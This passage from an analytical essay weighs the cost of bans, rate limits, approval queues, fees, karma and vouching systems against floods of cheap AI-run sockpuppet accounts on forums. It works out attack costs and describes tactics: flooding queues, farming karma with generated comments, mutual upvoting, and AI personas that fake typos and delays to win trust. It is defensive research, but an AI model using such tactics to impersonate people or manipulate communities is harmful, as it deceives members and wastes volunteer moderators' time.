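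Moderators can therefore make an attack less profitable by removing accounts faster or by making new accounts more expensive. Halving the number of posts that get through moves the break-even point as much as doubling the price of an account, without charging honest newcomers anything. Deleting an account's posts when banning it also helps, because a link that disappears within an hour is worth less than one that stays up for years.

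Moderators don't have to catch every post. If each post has a one-in-seven chance of getting the account banned, an average of six posts will stay up before the ban, and at these prices the operator only breaks even. But this assumes that every account is equally easy to notice. If moderators ban nine accounts after two posts each and miss a tenth account that makes 100 posts, the operator spends $3.00 and gains $5.90. The Zurich team's accounts on r/changemyview averaged about 52 comments each, even though Reddit removed 21 of the 34 accounts. Digg banned tens of thousands of accounts and still couldn't trust its votes.

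On a forum that asks only for an email address, an account may cost a cent or less. If a single post is worth five cents to the attacker, even a ban right after the first post comes too late to make the attack unprofitable. The forum then has to make accounts more expensive or check newcomers' posts before anyone else sees them.

The break-even rule doesn't apply to an operator who wants to do damage, because he isn't trying to get his money back. He may simply want to waste the volunteers' time. At 30 cents each, he can buy 333 accounts for $100. If noticing, checking and banning each one takes a minute, removing them all takes five and a half hours. That is about six weeks of moderation at the eight minutes a day that Li and colleagues found for an average subreddit.

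Faster bans still protect readers from such an operator, but they don't reduce the number of accounts moderators have to deal with. A higher price per account does, because his budget then buys fewer of them. At the Japanese price, his $100 buys only 20 accounts.

### Banning early, and banning by mistake

Some people who run forums argue that moderators should trust their own judgment and ban early, without waiting for proof. When the discussion gets worse, the members who care most about its quality are usually the first to leave, because they have other places to go. Their departure lowers the quality further, and fewer good newcomers replace them. By the time a troublemaker has done something that nobody could defend, the community may already have lost its best members. Those who argue for early bans think moderators tend to hesitate too long because they doubt themselves or fear accusations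 of censorship.

These forum owners also distrust precise rules, since some people will post right up to the limit of any rule. They add that a ban from one forum is a small punishment because the person can join another. Members can also leave if a moderator is unjust.

Easily generated text strengthens parts of this argument. The posters who waste the most time write just well enough that members feel they have to answer. Any operator can now produce such posts all day and have a model check each one against the published rules. A moderator who waits for a clear violation may wait for months, as the Zurich accounts' calm and often persuasive comments suggest.

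The main objection to banning on a hunch is that moderators will ban some genuine people. Moderators on r/AskHistorians have banned real people they mistook for bots. An operator can replace a lost account for 30 cents, but a regular may lose a place where people know them and years of friendships with people who may not be on other forums. In Chang and Danescu-Niculescu-Mizil's data, newcomers were more likely than experienced editors to leave after a block, so a forum that bans too readily may also lose newcomers who would have become regulars.

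How sure a moderator should be that an account is hostile before banning it depends on what the ban would achieve. Let H be the harm that banning a hostile account prevents, and W the harm of banning a genuine member. A ban does more good than harm on average if the probability that the account is hostile exceeds W / (W + H).

Suppose that a hostile account does one unit of harm a day and a wrongful ban does 20. If a ban makes a troll give up who would otherwise have stayed for 100 days, a moderator needs to be only 17% sure that the account is hostile for the ban to be worthwhile. If the troll returns after five days, roughly the typical gap on Wikipedia, the moderator must be 80% sure. If software has a replacement account posting within an hour, the moderator must be 99.8% sure.

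The numbers are invented and leave out any deterrent effect on others, but they show a weakness in the case for early bans. That case was strongest when a ban removed someone for good. As accounts become cheaper and faster to replace, each correct ban achieves less, while a wrongful ban does as much harm as before. Early bans still make sense against human troublemakers who tend not to come back, and against spammers who leave once they lose money.

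Appeals can undo some mistaken bans, but a campaign's operator can appeal too. On Wikipedia, editors who apologized were less likely to reoffend, but a model can now write a convincing apology for every banned account. A long history in the community is better evidence of good faith, and it justifies more patience with regulars than with new accounts. When moderators are unsure about a new account, they can hold its posts for review instead of banning it, so a genuine newcomer has to wait a few hours but can stay.

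## Do rate limits, approval queues and entry barriers still help?

A forum can restrict new accounts before anyone knows whether they are hostile. It can cap how much they post, hold their posts for approval, or make people wait, write an application or pay. It can also stop accepting new members. Language models have made written applications a much weaker barrier but have hardly weakened fees. Caps, queues and waiting periods still help where accounts are expensive or attackers are impatient. All of these barriers also keep out some genuine people.

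### What each barrier makes scarce

A rate limit caps how often an account may post in a given period, so an operator who wants to post more needs more accounts. When a surge of newcomers reached LessWrong, its staff considered a default of one comment a day and one post a week, but adopted a looser limit. *Automatic Rate Limiting on LessWrong* gives the rules as of January 2025: anyone with less than 5 karma (total upvotes minus downvotes) may write three comments a day and two posts a week. At −1 karma or below, the limit drops to one comment a day and one post every two weeks. The staff wanted a limit that most newcomers wouldn't notice when getting started, but that would keep a bad one from posting much.

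Chat servers often have a slow mode, which makes each account wait a set time between messages. It calms heated arguments between people, but if the wait is one minute, 20 accounts can still post 20 messages a minute.

An approval queue makes moderators' attention the scarce resource. The forum of the Rubin Observatory, an astronomy project, used to let new users post immediately. After spam from bots increased, its administrators announced in *New user permissions and availability of posts* that a moderator would have to approve each newcomer's first five posts.

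Other rules require time or activity. On Discourse forums, a new account normally escapes the tightest restrictions after opening five topics, reading 30 posts and spending ten minutes on them, as a member of a programming forum explains in *Restrictions on postings by new users*. Software can do this in ten minutes on as many accounts as the operator likes, but a minimum account age is harder to rush.

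Written applications require some knowledge of the community, and fees require money. CoSocial, a Mastodon server, charges $50 a year. Closed registration makes accounts scarce because nobody can open a new one.

### How many accounts does it take to fill a queue?

Suppose three moderators each make 40 decisions a day, so together they can clear 120 posts. At 30 seconds per decision, this takes an hour in total, far more than the eight minutes a day that moderators spent on an average subreddit in Li and colleagues' logs. If 50 genuine newcomers and 500 false accounts arrive and each submits the one post a day it is allowed, the queue receives 550 posts a day and the backlog grows by 430. After a week the backlog is 3,010 posts, and a newcomer who joins the end of the queue will wait 25 days. Only one post in 11 is genuine, so the moderators spend most of their hour reading posts from the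 false accounts.

An operator can overload these moderators with far fewer than 500 accounts. If moderators can make M decisions a day, N genuine newcomers are posting, and the cap is k posts per account per day, the backlog starts to grow when the number of false accounts exceeds:

M/k − N

With a cap of one post a day, that is 120 − 50, or 70 accounts. With a cap of one post a week, it is 840 − 50, or 790. A tighter cap therefore does help, but how much it helps depends on what an account costs:

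| Price of an account | Cost of filling the queue, one post a day | Cost of filling the queue, one post a week |
|---|---|---|
| 1 cent (email address only) | $0.70 | $7.90 |
| 30 cents (typical phone check) | $21 | $237 |
| $4.93 (phone check in Japan) | $345 | $3,895 |
| $50 (CoSocial's fee) | $3,500 | $39,500 |

On a forum that asks only for an email address, even the weekly cap adds only about $7 to the cost of an attack, but it makes every honest newcomer wait a week between posts. If moderators ban each false account when they reject its post, the operator has to keep buying replacements, up to 70 a day under the daily cap. At 30 cents each, that is $21 a day, which would deter some people with a grudge but probably not all.

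A cap on all newcomers together protects the members better. Suppose that the forum accepts 120 newcomer posts a day, chosen by lottery, and refuses the rest. However many accounts the operator opens, the moderators never face a backlog. But a genuine newcomer has only a 22% chance of getting a post in on any given day and waits four or five days on average. If the operator opens 5,000 accounts, the average wait rises to six weeks. (First come, first served would be worse, since software can submit its posts the moment the day's quota opens.)

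A spammer earns nothing from posts stuck in an approval queue, but a saboteur might still get what he wants, because flooding the queue can keep new members out of a forum even if none of his hostile posts are published.

LessWrong's moderators look over about 20 posts and comments a day from newer users. Seven new accounts using their full allowance of three comments a day would double that. The site's staff thought the rate limits had a fairly small effect, mostly because they had set them high, though they found it hard to separate the limits' effect from the effects of other changes. One moderator found that people took a rate limit much better than a temporary ban, and that a rate limit was easier to reverse.

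Limits that depend on votes have their own weaknesses. A single downvote can take a newcomer from zero karma to −1, which limits them to one comment a day, so a sockpuppet that can vote could easily silence newcomers. LessWrong requires several downvoters before it imposes its stricter limits, but its staff conceded in the discussion below the rules that anyone who comments a lot will already have a few, so one strong downvote can trigger a limit. Members also noticed that someone under a limit based on their last 20 contributions could post bland comments, which language models are good at writing, until the unpopular ones dropped out of the count.

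### What approval queues did to Facebook groups

The best evidence on approval queues predates ChatGPT. *Post Approvals in Online Communities* (Horta Ribeiro, Cheng and West, 2022) used data collected in 2021 on 233,402 Facebook groups, 8,767 of which started requiring approval for posts during the study. It matched these with groups that had similar activity and moderation over the previous four weeks but did not turn approvals on. The matching matters because groups tended to turn approvals on after a sudden rise in reported posts, and some of those surges would have died down anyway.

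Groups that turned on post approval went from about 80 published posts a day to about 30, while the matched groups saw no such fall. Leaders approved around 63% of submissions in the average group. Submissions also fell, from 76 a day at the start to 58 after four weeks. Published posts drew more comments each, 13.4 compared with 7.6 before, but total comments fell from about 400 a day to 233.

Members reported 0.10% of posts after the change, down from 0.75%. The share in the matched groups fell only from 0.78% to 0.60%. Some of this improvement is automatic because members can't report a post that a moderator has already rejected, though a queue is meant to keep such posts out of sight.

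On average, leaders didn't spend significantly more time in their groups after the change, but the share of that time they spent on moderation tools rose from 25% to about 45%, and groups tended to appoint more leaders. Leaders of the largest groups spent more time, and those of smaller groups spent less. That is encouraging for a small forum, but the smaller groups included some with a couple of thousand members, and the study covered only four weeks after the change. Its authors had ties to Facebook's owner, Meta, which gave them data that outsiders couldn't get. None of the groups is known to have faced an operator who was trying to fill the queue.

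A queue also relies on moderators recognising bad posts. An operator can get past a rule like Rubin's by having each account write five harmless replies, after which the account can post freely. For 500 accounts, that is 2,500 replies, which cost about 85 cents to generate and take moderators nearly 21 hours to read at 30 seconds each.

The Rubin forum's rules unintentionally delayed a British contributor's warning about an outage for several hours, presumably because the moderators were in another time zone. He had already made nine posts, but a second rule required approval for anyone below a certain "trust level", Discourse's measure of how much a member has taken part. An administrator raised his level by hand, and the forum then lowered the threshold for everyone.

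Wikipedia shows that a queue can hold back good work for much longer. Research reported by infoDOCKET (2014) found that articles that began as reviewed drafts almost always survived on the English Wikipedia. But sending newcomers to the draft queue appeared to substantially reduce the number of successful articles they produced, presumably because of the large backlog. In 2017, Wikipedia ran a trial in which only confirmed accounts (those a few days old with a few edits) could publish articles directly. According to the *Post trial Research Report*, newcomers wrote drafts instead, and draft reviewers appeared to struggle with the same kind of backlog that reviewers of new articles had complained about.

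Editors made the restriction permanent in 2018 with 88.8% support, The Signpost (2018) reported. They had already passed the barrier, and people it had put off were unlikely to vote.

### Why written applications stopped working

An application can screen out dishonest people if it is too much trouble for them but easy for honest applicants. Language models have removed most of that trouble, as a spammer's successful application to woof.group suggests.

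Employers had the same problem. Galdin and Silbert (2025), in *Making Talk Cheap*, studied applications for small coding jobs on Freelancer.com, where workers send a short written proposal and name a price. They had a language model rate how closely each proposal fitted the job, and used click records to estimate how long the worker had spent on it. Before language models became common, a well-tailored proposal signaled effort, and effort predicted whether the worker would finish the job. A one standard deviation increase in tailoring raised a worker's chance of being hired as much as bidding $26 less, on jobs where bids ranged from $30 to $250.

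Afterwards, employers paid much less attention to how well proposals were tailored, and tailoring no longer predicted whether the person they hired would complete the work. Among proposals written with the site's own AI tool, the better-tailored ones tended to come from people who had put in less effort.

*Signaling in the Age of AI* (Cui, Dias and Ye, 2025) studies a job platform where only some workers had access to an AI tool for writing cover letters. Access made their letters more tailored. After the tool arrived, the correlation between tailoring and hearing back from an employer fell by 52%, and employers gave more weight to workers' job histories instead.

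Forum moderators might also look at what an applicant has posted elsewhere. However, Galdin and Silbert estimated that a worker's visible characteristics, including their reputation on the site, accounted for only about 3% of the differences in ability. Moderators only need to judge whether an applicant is genuine, which is easier than judging ability as an employer must. But many genuine applicants have no public history, or have good reasons not to link it to a forum about their sex life.

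A membership application is now close to useless for testing whether the applicant is a person, but it can still keep a forum on topic by turning away people who came by mistake. Moderators can also use it to ask about something that isn't online, such as what happened at last month's meet-up, although this only admits people who already know the community.

### Waiting out the patient operator

A waiting period before new accounts can post lasts just as long for someone with a better model, so it is a real obstacle to anyone who decides to disrupt a forum that same day. It also makes bans more effective against people who have no spare account. In the earlier example, a moderator had to be 80% sure that someone was a troll before banning them if the troll would return after five days, but needs to be only 40% sure if new accounts can't post for 30 days.

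None of this applies to an operator who prepares. If he opens ten accounts a day, a 30-day wait delays him for the first month, but after that ten accounts become usable every day. He may also have accounts that predate the rule.

A forum can require activity as well as age, so that accounts can't simply sit idle. If 500 accounts each post one comment a day for six months, the operator can generate all 90,000 comments for about $31. Getting the accounts through phone checks at 30 cents each would cost another $150. The activity requirement does give moderators six months of behaviour to examine, and the accounts have to avoid being banned, but it also means that members spend that time talking to software.

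Making people wait also doesn't help distinguish an operator from a newcomer. It works by making the operator lose interest, and an honest person with a question about a broken boiler will lose interest much sooner.

### Making people pay

Cheap AI-generated text has weakened fees less than any other barrier. At CoSocial's price of $50, 500 accounts cost $25,000. A spammer who earns five cents a post would need 1,000 surviving posts to recover the cost of one account, compared with six if an account cost 30 cents. Someone with a grudge and $100 could buy two accounts at CoSocial's price, compared with 333 at 30 cents each.

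A fee is the only barrier that would also make the operator pay for the community's defence. At $20 an hour, one $50 fee buys two and a half hours of moderation, enough for 300 decisions at 30 seconds each.

One CoSocial member doubted that any existing spammer could stay profitable after paying the fee, and thought it was probably much higher than necessary. That seems right for spam, since even with a single payment of $5, an account would have to make 100 posts to break even, more than most spam accounts are likely to manage on a well-run forum. A determined saboteur might still pay the fee or use stolen cards.

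The drawback of a fee is that genuine members pay as much per account as an operator does, and $50 means much more to a student than to a marketing firm. Paying by card can also reveal a person's name, which could keep closeted people away from a server like woof.group. A forum could let newcomers choose between paying and waiting, but an operator would choose whichever was easier, and a patient one would avoid the fee by waiting.

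### What barriers cost genuine newcomers

Requiring even a free account puts many people off. *The Hidden Costs of Requiring Accounts* (Hill and Shaw, 2020) studied 136 wikis, sites that volunteers write together, on the hosting service Wikia. All had let anyone edit, then suddenly required people to log in. The study compared each wiki in the eight weeks before and after the change, allowing for whether it was already growing or shrinking.

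In a typical wiki, edits that someone later undid fell from 44 a week to 10, a drop of 77%. Good edits, meaning those that nobody undid, fell from 617 to 409, a drop of 34%. The requirement therefore deterred about six good edits for every bad one.

People who already had accounts also made fewer good edits, even though the new rule only required them to log in. Hill and Shaw suggest that contributions from strangers, including poor ones, give regulars something to respond to. A forum that keeps newcomers out may therefore lose some of its regulars' activity too.

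This is a quasi-experiment because the wikis' administrators chose when to make the change, possibly when something else was about to happen. There was also no comparison group. Good edits fell on 86 wikis but rose on 50. The overall pattern is still strong, and the paper concludes that most such communities should keep letting people contribute without an account.

A community under attack might reasonably decide otherwise. Only about one edit in 15 on these wikis was bad before the change. If an attack had raised the number of bad edits tenfold and the requirement had still stopped 77% of them, it would have prevented about 340 bad edits a week while losing 208 good ones. But there is little reason to expect the same 77%, because casual vandals gave up when they saw a sign-up form, while an operator's software fills it in. A forum facing such an operator could lose a third of its good contributions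 and still receive most of the bad ones.

Newcomers who get past entry barriers may still leave if moderators treat them badly. Halfaker, Geiger and colleagues (2012), in *The Rise and Decline of an Open Collaboration System*, studied why the number of active editors on the English Wikipedia began falling in 2007. They randomly sampled 100 newcomers from each half-year and had volunteers judge, without seeing the dates, whether each person's first edits were in good faith. The share of good-faith newcomers had been steady at about 80% since 2006, so a decline in newcomers' quality didn't explain the loss.

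Between the first half of 2006 and the first half of 2007, the share of good Wikipedia newcomers who had an edit undone in their first session rose from 6.1% to 18.2%. The share still editing at least two months later fell from 25.6% to 11.7%. Each figure is based on only about 80 people. Rejection probably explains part of the decline, because in every period newcomers whose work was rejected were less likely to stay. It can't explain all of it, because newcomers whose work wasn't rejected also became less likely to stay over the years.

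Wikipedia's editors built fast tools to cope with vandalism, and the tools seem to have made rejection worse for newcomers. When a newcomer tried to discuss an undone edit, editors who had used a tool called Huggle replied only 7% of the time, while those who had worked by hand replied more than half the time. A volunteer clearing 120 queued posts a day will be tempted to skip replies too, because even a short personal reply takes longer than the decision itself. An attack that fills the queue uses up the time for writing replies.

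Strict rules don't always ruin a community. r/NoSleep, a subreddit for horror stories, had about 240,000 subscribers in May 2014 when Reddit began subscribing every new user to it automatically. The number doubled in less than a month. Kiene, Monroy-Hernández and Hill (2016), in *Surviving an "Eternal September"*, interviewed 12 members, writers and moderators to find out how it coped. (The title refers to 1994, when a permanent stream of new users began arriving on the Usenet discussion network and, according to the regulars, ruined it.)

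Interviewees credited about a dozen well-organised moderators, members who downvoted posts that broke the rules, and software that handled simple cases. The subreddit also limited each writer to one story every 24 hours, so no newcomer could fill the page. Some people found the moderation too strict. Moderators had to remove comments that praised a story, because everyone was supposed to pretend it was true, and one writer said he contributed less as a result. Only one of the 12 interviewees described himself as a former member, so the study may have missed people who left because of the surge or the rules.

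The newcomers to r/NoSleep were also horror fans who wanted to be there. A person who broke a rule could read it, fix the story and post it again the next day. The daily limit worked because most people had one account. An operator running many accounts might learn the rules even faster, but only to get past the moderators.

### Closing registration

Closing registration stops new false accounts immediately and takes no moderator time. An operator can still post from the accounts he already has, which is another reason for him to open them early. Closing registration also keeps out genuine newcomers, unless existing members can invite them.

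A forum can't stay closed to new members for long without shrinking. If it has 200 active members and a fifth of them leave each year, about 100 will be left after three years. But closing for a few days can give volunteers time to clear a backlog, and it turns away far fewer newcomers than a permanent barrier. A forum can use tight rate limits and approval queues the same way, switching them on when false accounts start arriving and relaxing them when they stop.

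An operator can exploit this by sending a few dozen accounts every time the forum reopens. The moderators then have to decide how much spam to accept to keep the forum open. Hill and Shaw's results suggest that they will tend to set the barrier too high, because they see every bad post that gets through but not the people who gave up at the sign-up page.

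## Can reputation and vouching keep attackers out?

A reputation system gives an account more visibility or rights as other members approve of its contributions. With vouching, a forum admits a newcomer when an existing member recommends them and takes responsibility for the choice. Generated text has made approval from strangers easy to get, so scores based on votes offer little protection against a patient attacker. Vouching offers more because the attacker has to win over particular people, though software may be able to do some of that persuading too.

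### Why newcomers have to earn trust

People protect their reputation if losing it would hurt them. *The Social Cost of Cheap Pseudonyms* (Friedman and Resnick, 2001) describes an eBay seller who, after a mix-up, sent the buyer more than the purchase price and asked him not to leave a negative comment. Someone who can change names freely doesn't have that worry. The paper also describes a woman who invented an eating disorder and an abusive boyfriend to win sympathy in an online support group. When members found her out, she moved to a group for survivors of sexual abuse, and then to another, where she claimed to be dying of AIDS.

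Impostors and the checks meant to stop them can both drive away honest people. After an impostor deceived a support group of about 400 parents of premature babies, many parents stopped posting. The group started checking that people really were parents, and the suspicion put off some newcomers.

Friedman and Resnick used a simple game to work out whether a community can avoid such distrust. In each round, players meet in random pairs and either cooperate or cheat. Two cooperators get one unit each. A cheat who meets a cooperator gets two units, and the victim loses one. Two cheats get nothing. After each round, a fraction α of the players leaves and is replaced by newcomers. Everyone can look up what each name has done, but not who is behind it.

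If names are permanent, players can cooperate with newcomers and punish anyone who cheated in the previous round. Cheating earns two units, one more than cooperating, but the punishment takes away more than that extra unit, so the cheater ends up worse off. If players can change names freely, a cheater can keep the two units, drop the name and return as a newcomer, with whom everyone cooperates.

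The players could threaten to stop cooperating altogether after a single offence. That would deter a rational cheat, but one malicious player or one accident would then ruin the community, and Friedman and Resnick think somebody would ruin it for fun. The workable arrangement is to make being a newcomer unpleasant. Veterans sometimes cheat newcomers, who have to cooperate anyway, and a newcomer who puts up with this for a round becomes a veteran. Friedman and Resnick call this "paying your dues".

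The dues have to cost a returning cheat at least the one unit he gained. If veterans cheat newcomers with probability q, a newcomer does worse than a veteran by (2 − α)q units in that round. The cheat is still in the game to pay this with probability 1 − α. Cheating therefore stops paying when:

(1 − α)(2 − α)q ≥ 1

If a fraction α = 0.1 of the players leave each round, veterans have to cheat newcomers about 58% of the time. An honest newcomer then averages slightly less than zero in the first round, while a veteran gets slightly more than one unit. The community loses α/(2 − α), or about 5%, of what full cooperation would bring. Friedman and Resnick proved that in a large community where people occasionally make mistakes, no stable arrangement does noticeably better.

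Five percent may understate the harm to a real forum, because newcomers there can give up and go elsewhere, which the game doesn't allow. Many Wikipedia newcomers left after other editors undid their first edits. The dues also deter only people who cheat for gain, and someone who enjoys the damage may accept them gladly.

Generated text undermines the game's assumption that dues hurt a cheat as much as an honest newcomer. On a forum, dues usually mean writing useful posts for a few months. If software lets the operator do this with a tenth of the effort, the forum has to demand ten times as much to deter him, and the honest newcomer has to do all of it by hand.

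Charging a fee for each name avoids mistreating newcomers but shuts out the poor. In one of Friedman and Resnick's examples, a given fee bothers a rich player only a hundredth as much as a poor one. If a tenth of the players leave each round, the fee has to exceed 100 units to stop rich players from cheating. A poor player can expect to gain only 10 units before leaving, so poor players never join.

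### Earning a score with generated text

Many forums limit what newcomers can do until members have upvoted their posts enough times. The Zurich team's accounts on r/changemyview collected more than 10,000 karma points from at most 1,783 comments, or between five and six points per comment. At that rate, an account reaches 100 points after 18 comments, which cost about 0.6 cents to generate at Claude Haiku 5.5's prices. Votes are scarcer on a small forum, but even at half a point per comment, an account would reach 100 points after 200 comments, which cost about 7 cents.

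The approval may be deserved. De Icaza (2026) estimates in *What Maintaining SwiftTerm Taught Me About AI Contributions* that AI plays a part in about 80% of the code changes people send to his project. The early AI fixes he saw were often wrong, but over the past year most have been roughly right. A project that rewards good work will therefore reward agents and their operators.

But an account's good work is weak evidence of what its operator will do next. *SybilGuard* (Yu, Kaminsky and colleagues, 2006), a proposed defence against false accounts, warned that such accounts can behave well at first and attack later, and that the attack can do far more harm than the earlier contributions did good. For example, the account behind the backdoor found in 2024 in xz, an open-source compression tool, had contributed to the project for about two years. *Tighter limits on outside contributions to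 open source projects* (Chiang, 2026) argues that restricting outsiders reduces the number of poor submissions but does nothing to stop attackers whom a project already trusts.

An agent can build this kind of history by itself. In early 2026, the security company Socket reported on an agent called Kai Gritun, whose harmless contributions to well-known projects had passed human review. The account also advertised paid help running OpenClaw. Socket called this "reputation farming", although nobody has shown that the operator planned an attack.

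False accounts can also vote for one another, and even Digg's paid staff couldn't solve the problem of fake votes. If an operator has n accounts and each upvotes all the others once, every account gains n − 1 points. Six accounts can therefore help each other reach a threshold of five points, and 20 accounts can give each other 380 votes in total. A forum can ignore votes from accounts with low scores, but an operator who earns real votes for the first few accounts can then use them to promote the rest.

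Replies can make the votes look natural. Kingsbury predicted on aphyr that networks of bots would respond warmly to each other, forcing moderators to sort through whole friendly conversations to find out what was going on.

### Accounts that vouch for each other

Asking for vouches instead of votes doesn't help if false accounts can vouch too. Douceur proved this for computer networks in *The Sybil Attack* (2002). If a system accepts any identity that q accepted identities vouch for, an attacker who controls q accepted identities can add any number of false ones.

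For example, a forum might require three members to vouch for each newcomer. The operator must first fool real members into vouching for three fake accounts. Those three can then vouch for as many more as the operator wants. Requiring ten vouches makes it harder to get the first accounts in, but the operator still has to do that only once.

Douceur also showed that testing newcomers one at a time fails. If a test takes effort to pass, an attacker can pass it once and then use the same resources to pass it again under another name. To prevent this, the forum would have to test every account at the same time. Written applications have the same weakness, because software that writes one can then write another.

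Both proofs support his general result that only a central authority can reliably stop one party from posing as many. *A Survey of Solutions to the Sybil Attack* notes that such an authority usually has to check people by hand or in person. Friedman and Resnick prefer a pseudonym that each person can get only once per community, which also depends on such a check.

### Limiting false accounts by their friends

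SybilGuard limits the number of false accounts rather than pursuing Douceur's impossible goal of keeping them all out. It starts with a map of who trusts whom. An operator can create a million accounts and connect them to each other however he likes, but to connect them to the real members he has to persuade a real person to trust one of them. Creating more accounts doesn't by itself give him more links to real members.

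In this method, every account sends a route of w steps through the map and registers with each member along it. Each member directs routes using a fixed random table that pairs every incoming link with an outgoing one, so every route that arrives from Anna leaves towards, say, Ben. To decide whether to accept a stranger, a member checks whether the stranger's route crosses their own. Real members' routes nearly always cross, because real social networks are well connected.

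A false account's route can reach the real members only over a link that the operator has won. All routes that cross the same link in the same direction merge and follow the same path from then on. They can differ only in how many steps they have already taken, and each stop has just one registration slot for each number of steps. No more than w false accounts can therefore get in over one link. With g links, the limit is:

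g × w

The formula doesn't include the total number of false accounts. *SybilLimit* (Yu, Gibbons and colleagues) improved on this by using many short routes instead of long ones. In the table, n is the number of real members, and the figures are for a simulated network of a million.

| | SybilGuard | SybilLimit |
|---|---|---|
| Growth in false accounts per link | √n × log n | log n |
| False accounts per link | about 2,000 | about 10 |
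| Links at which the guarantee fails | about 15,000 | about 100,000 |
| Links needed to outnumber real members | 500 | nearly 100,000 |

They also proved that SybilLimit is close to the best that any method of this type can do.

Suppose a forum has 200 real members, and each link to a real member lets in at most ten false accounts. The figure of ten is only for illustration, since the experiments used much larger networks. An operator with 5,000 accounts who has befriended three members can get at most 30 accepted. Opening another 5,000 accounts would not raise that limit, but befriending a fourth member would raise it to 40. He would need to befriend at least 20 members for his accepted accounts to match the number of real members.

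A small forum's administrator can get a similar effect without routes or registration slots by capping how many people each member may vouch for. In both cases, the protection depends on how hard it is for an attacker to win a link. SybilGuard assumes strong ties, such as those between colleagues or relatives, rather than friendships in chat rooms. It describes befriending many honest people in real life as "quite difficult to do on a large scale".

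### How hard is it to befriend real members?

False accounts easily made friends with real users on Renren, then China's largest social network. *Uncovering Social Network Sybils in the Wild* (Yang, Wilson and colleagues, 2011) covers more than 660,000 false accounts that the company had caught. In a closely checked sample of 1,000, people accepted 26% of the false accounts' friend requests, compared with 79% of those from ordinary users. The lower rate was still enough because sending requests took almost no effort. The operators approached popular users, who were less careful about strangers, and 77% of the false accounts claimed to be women.

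Only a fifth of the false accounts were linked to another false account. The largest connected group had 63,541 accounts, with about 135,000 links to each other and 9.8 million to real users, or 155 per account. A limit of ten false accounts per link to a real user is useless here, because the operators already had far more of those links than accounts.

This means a forum can't treat ordinary online friendships, follows or upvotes as vouches. It doesn't refute the mathematics, since Renren friendships were much weaker than the ties SybilGuard requires. Later methods cope better with many links to false accounts. *SybilFrame* (2015) reports nearly perfect results with up to 20,000 such links, but its test added artificial false accounts to a sample of about 4,000 Facebook users. The test also used a fixed map of links, while real attackers can drop old links and form new ones over time.

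The operators on Renren were clumsy, and Yang and colleagues caught their false accounts by their behavior instead. The accounts sent friend requests quickly, had many of them refused, and befriended people who didn't know each other. A few simple thresholds based on these habits caught 98.7% of the false accounts in the sample and wrongly flagged 0.5% of the real ones. A patient AI persona could avoid all three habits by spending months in one community and getting to know people who already know each other.

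*Love, Lies, and Language Models* (Gressel, Pankajakshan and colleagues, 2025) tested how well software can win trust over a week. The researchers told 22 participants they would chat with two people, but one was a language model with an invented life story. The software split its messages into short bursts, added typing errors, waited before answering and restarted conversations that had gone quiet. At the end of the week, both chat partners asked the participant to install a harmless app.

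Participants trusted the AI persona more than the human, and 46% installed its app, compared with 18% who installed the human's. They sent the AI persona roughly 70% to 80% of their messages. A few wondered whether it was a machine, but nearly all of them convinced themselves it wasn't. When it forgot a participant's name, it apologised for being forgetful, and the participant accepted this.

The study is small, and most of the participants came from a university. The researchers required them to chat for at least 15 minutes a day, whereas a persona on a forum first has to get strangers to answer. The human partners also weren't professional scammers. Still, the models were from early 2025, and today's are much better.

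Community members might stay friends with a bot after discovering what it is. *Personalized Large Language Models Can Increase the Belief Accuracy of Social Networks* (2025) reports an experiment in which participants chose to follow a bot although some suspected that it was artificial. That bot gave accurate information, so they may have had good reason to follow it.

An operator can use AI to build a friendship cheaply, even if it takes three months. At 20 messages a day, the persona sends 1,800 messages. If the model reads 4,000 tokens of notes and recent conversation before writing each 50-token message, the attempt costs about 77 cents with Claude Haiku 5.5. If one attempt in five succeeds, the operator in the earlier example needs 100 attempts to make 20 friends. Those attempts cost about $77 with Haiku, or about $6,100 with Claude Fable 5.2, a top model. A person who spent 20 minutes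 a day on each attempt would need 3,000 hours.

The limit on false accounts per link still holds under this calculation, but it is a weaker defence than it was because links are now much easier to get. How much easier is uncertain, because neither experiment tested whether people would stake their own standing on someone, which is different from liking them enough to install an app.

A forum can require more than a friend's recommendation. Kingsbury considered giving invitations only to people who had met a moderator in person. An attacker can meet a moderator once and then hand the account to software, but he can't easily show up as 20 different people.

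### Scores that depend on who is looking

In 2023, volunteers prototyped EigenKarma, a compromise between votes and vouching. It calculates scores separately for each reader from that reader's own upvotes, and there is no public score. If you upvote someone, the system counts that as a little trust in them and less in the people they upvote. A post with a million upvotes from strangers may therefore have no weight for you.

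For example, suppose trust divides in proportion to upvotes. If Anna has given a fifth of her upvotes to Carl, and Carl has given a tenth of his to an AI persona, the persona gets 2% of Anna's trust. If the persona then upvotes 1,000 sockpuppets, the sockpuppets share at most that 2%. They can't raise the total by voting for one another, because Anna's trust reaches them only through Carl.

Traders on a Bitcoin chat channel used a simpler version. Before dealing with a stranger, they checked whether anyone they had rated had rated that stranger. Scammers' accounts could rate each other highly, but the regular traders hadn't rated them.

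EigenKarma makes upvoting riskier because each upvote gives the comment's author some of the reader's trust. People upvote a funny comment far more casually than they would vouch for its author, so a persona that wins plenty of real upvotes still gains trust. The system also weakens privacy, because someone can open a blank account, upvote one member and see roughly whom that member trusts. This would help an operator choose whom to befriend. Newcomers are invisible until someone upvotes them. The volunteers were testing the system in a few communities, which isn't evidence that it withstands an attack.

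### Vouch and invitation trees

Other open-source projects besides Matplotlib have had a flood of poor AI-written code, and some projects are trying explicit vouching in response. Mitchell Hashimoto, who runs the terminal program Ghostty, released a tool for this in February 2026. He explains in *Vouch* (mitchellh, 2026) that the effort of contributing no longer filters out poor code.

Vouch keeps a plain text file with the names of people who may contribute. A project can use this file to automatically close proposed changes from anyone else. Maintainers add a person by writing "vouch" in a comment, or block one by writing "denounce", with an optional reason. Each project decides whom to vouch for and what effect that has. A project can also use other projects' lists, so someone whom one project trusts can start contributing to another immediately.

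By default, only people with certain permissions on a project can vouch. According to It's FOSS's *Mitchell Hashimoto Launches 'Vouch' to Fight AI Slop in Open Source Ecosystem*, a contributor they have vouched for can't vouch for others. This prevents the chain of false accounts that Douceur described from starting. A later release by mitchellh lets a project name its vouchers in a second file. That spreads the work, but each added voucher is another person an operator could fool.

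Getting vouched for is deliberately easy. On Hashimoto's own projects, people introduce themselves and describe what they would like to contribute. This stops people who submit code without a word to anyone, which is the tool's main purpose. It won't stop an operator whose software can write a plausible introduction, as the software used at woof.group apparently could. The maintainers still review code before accepting it, so a bad vouch wastes their time but doesn't let the newcomer change the software. Discussion forums often have no second check, so a bad vouch there lets the newcomer post freely.

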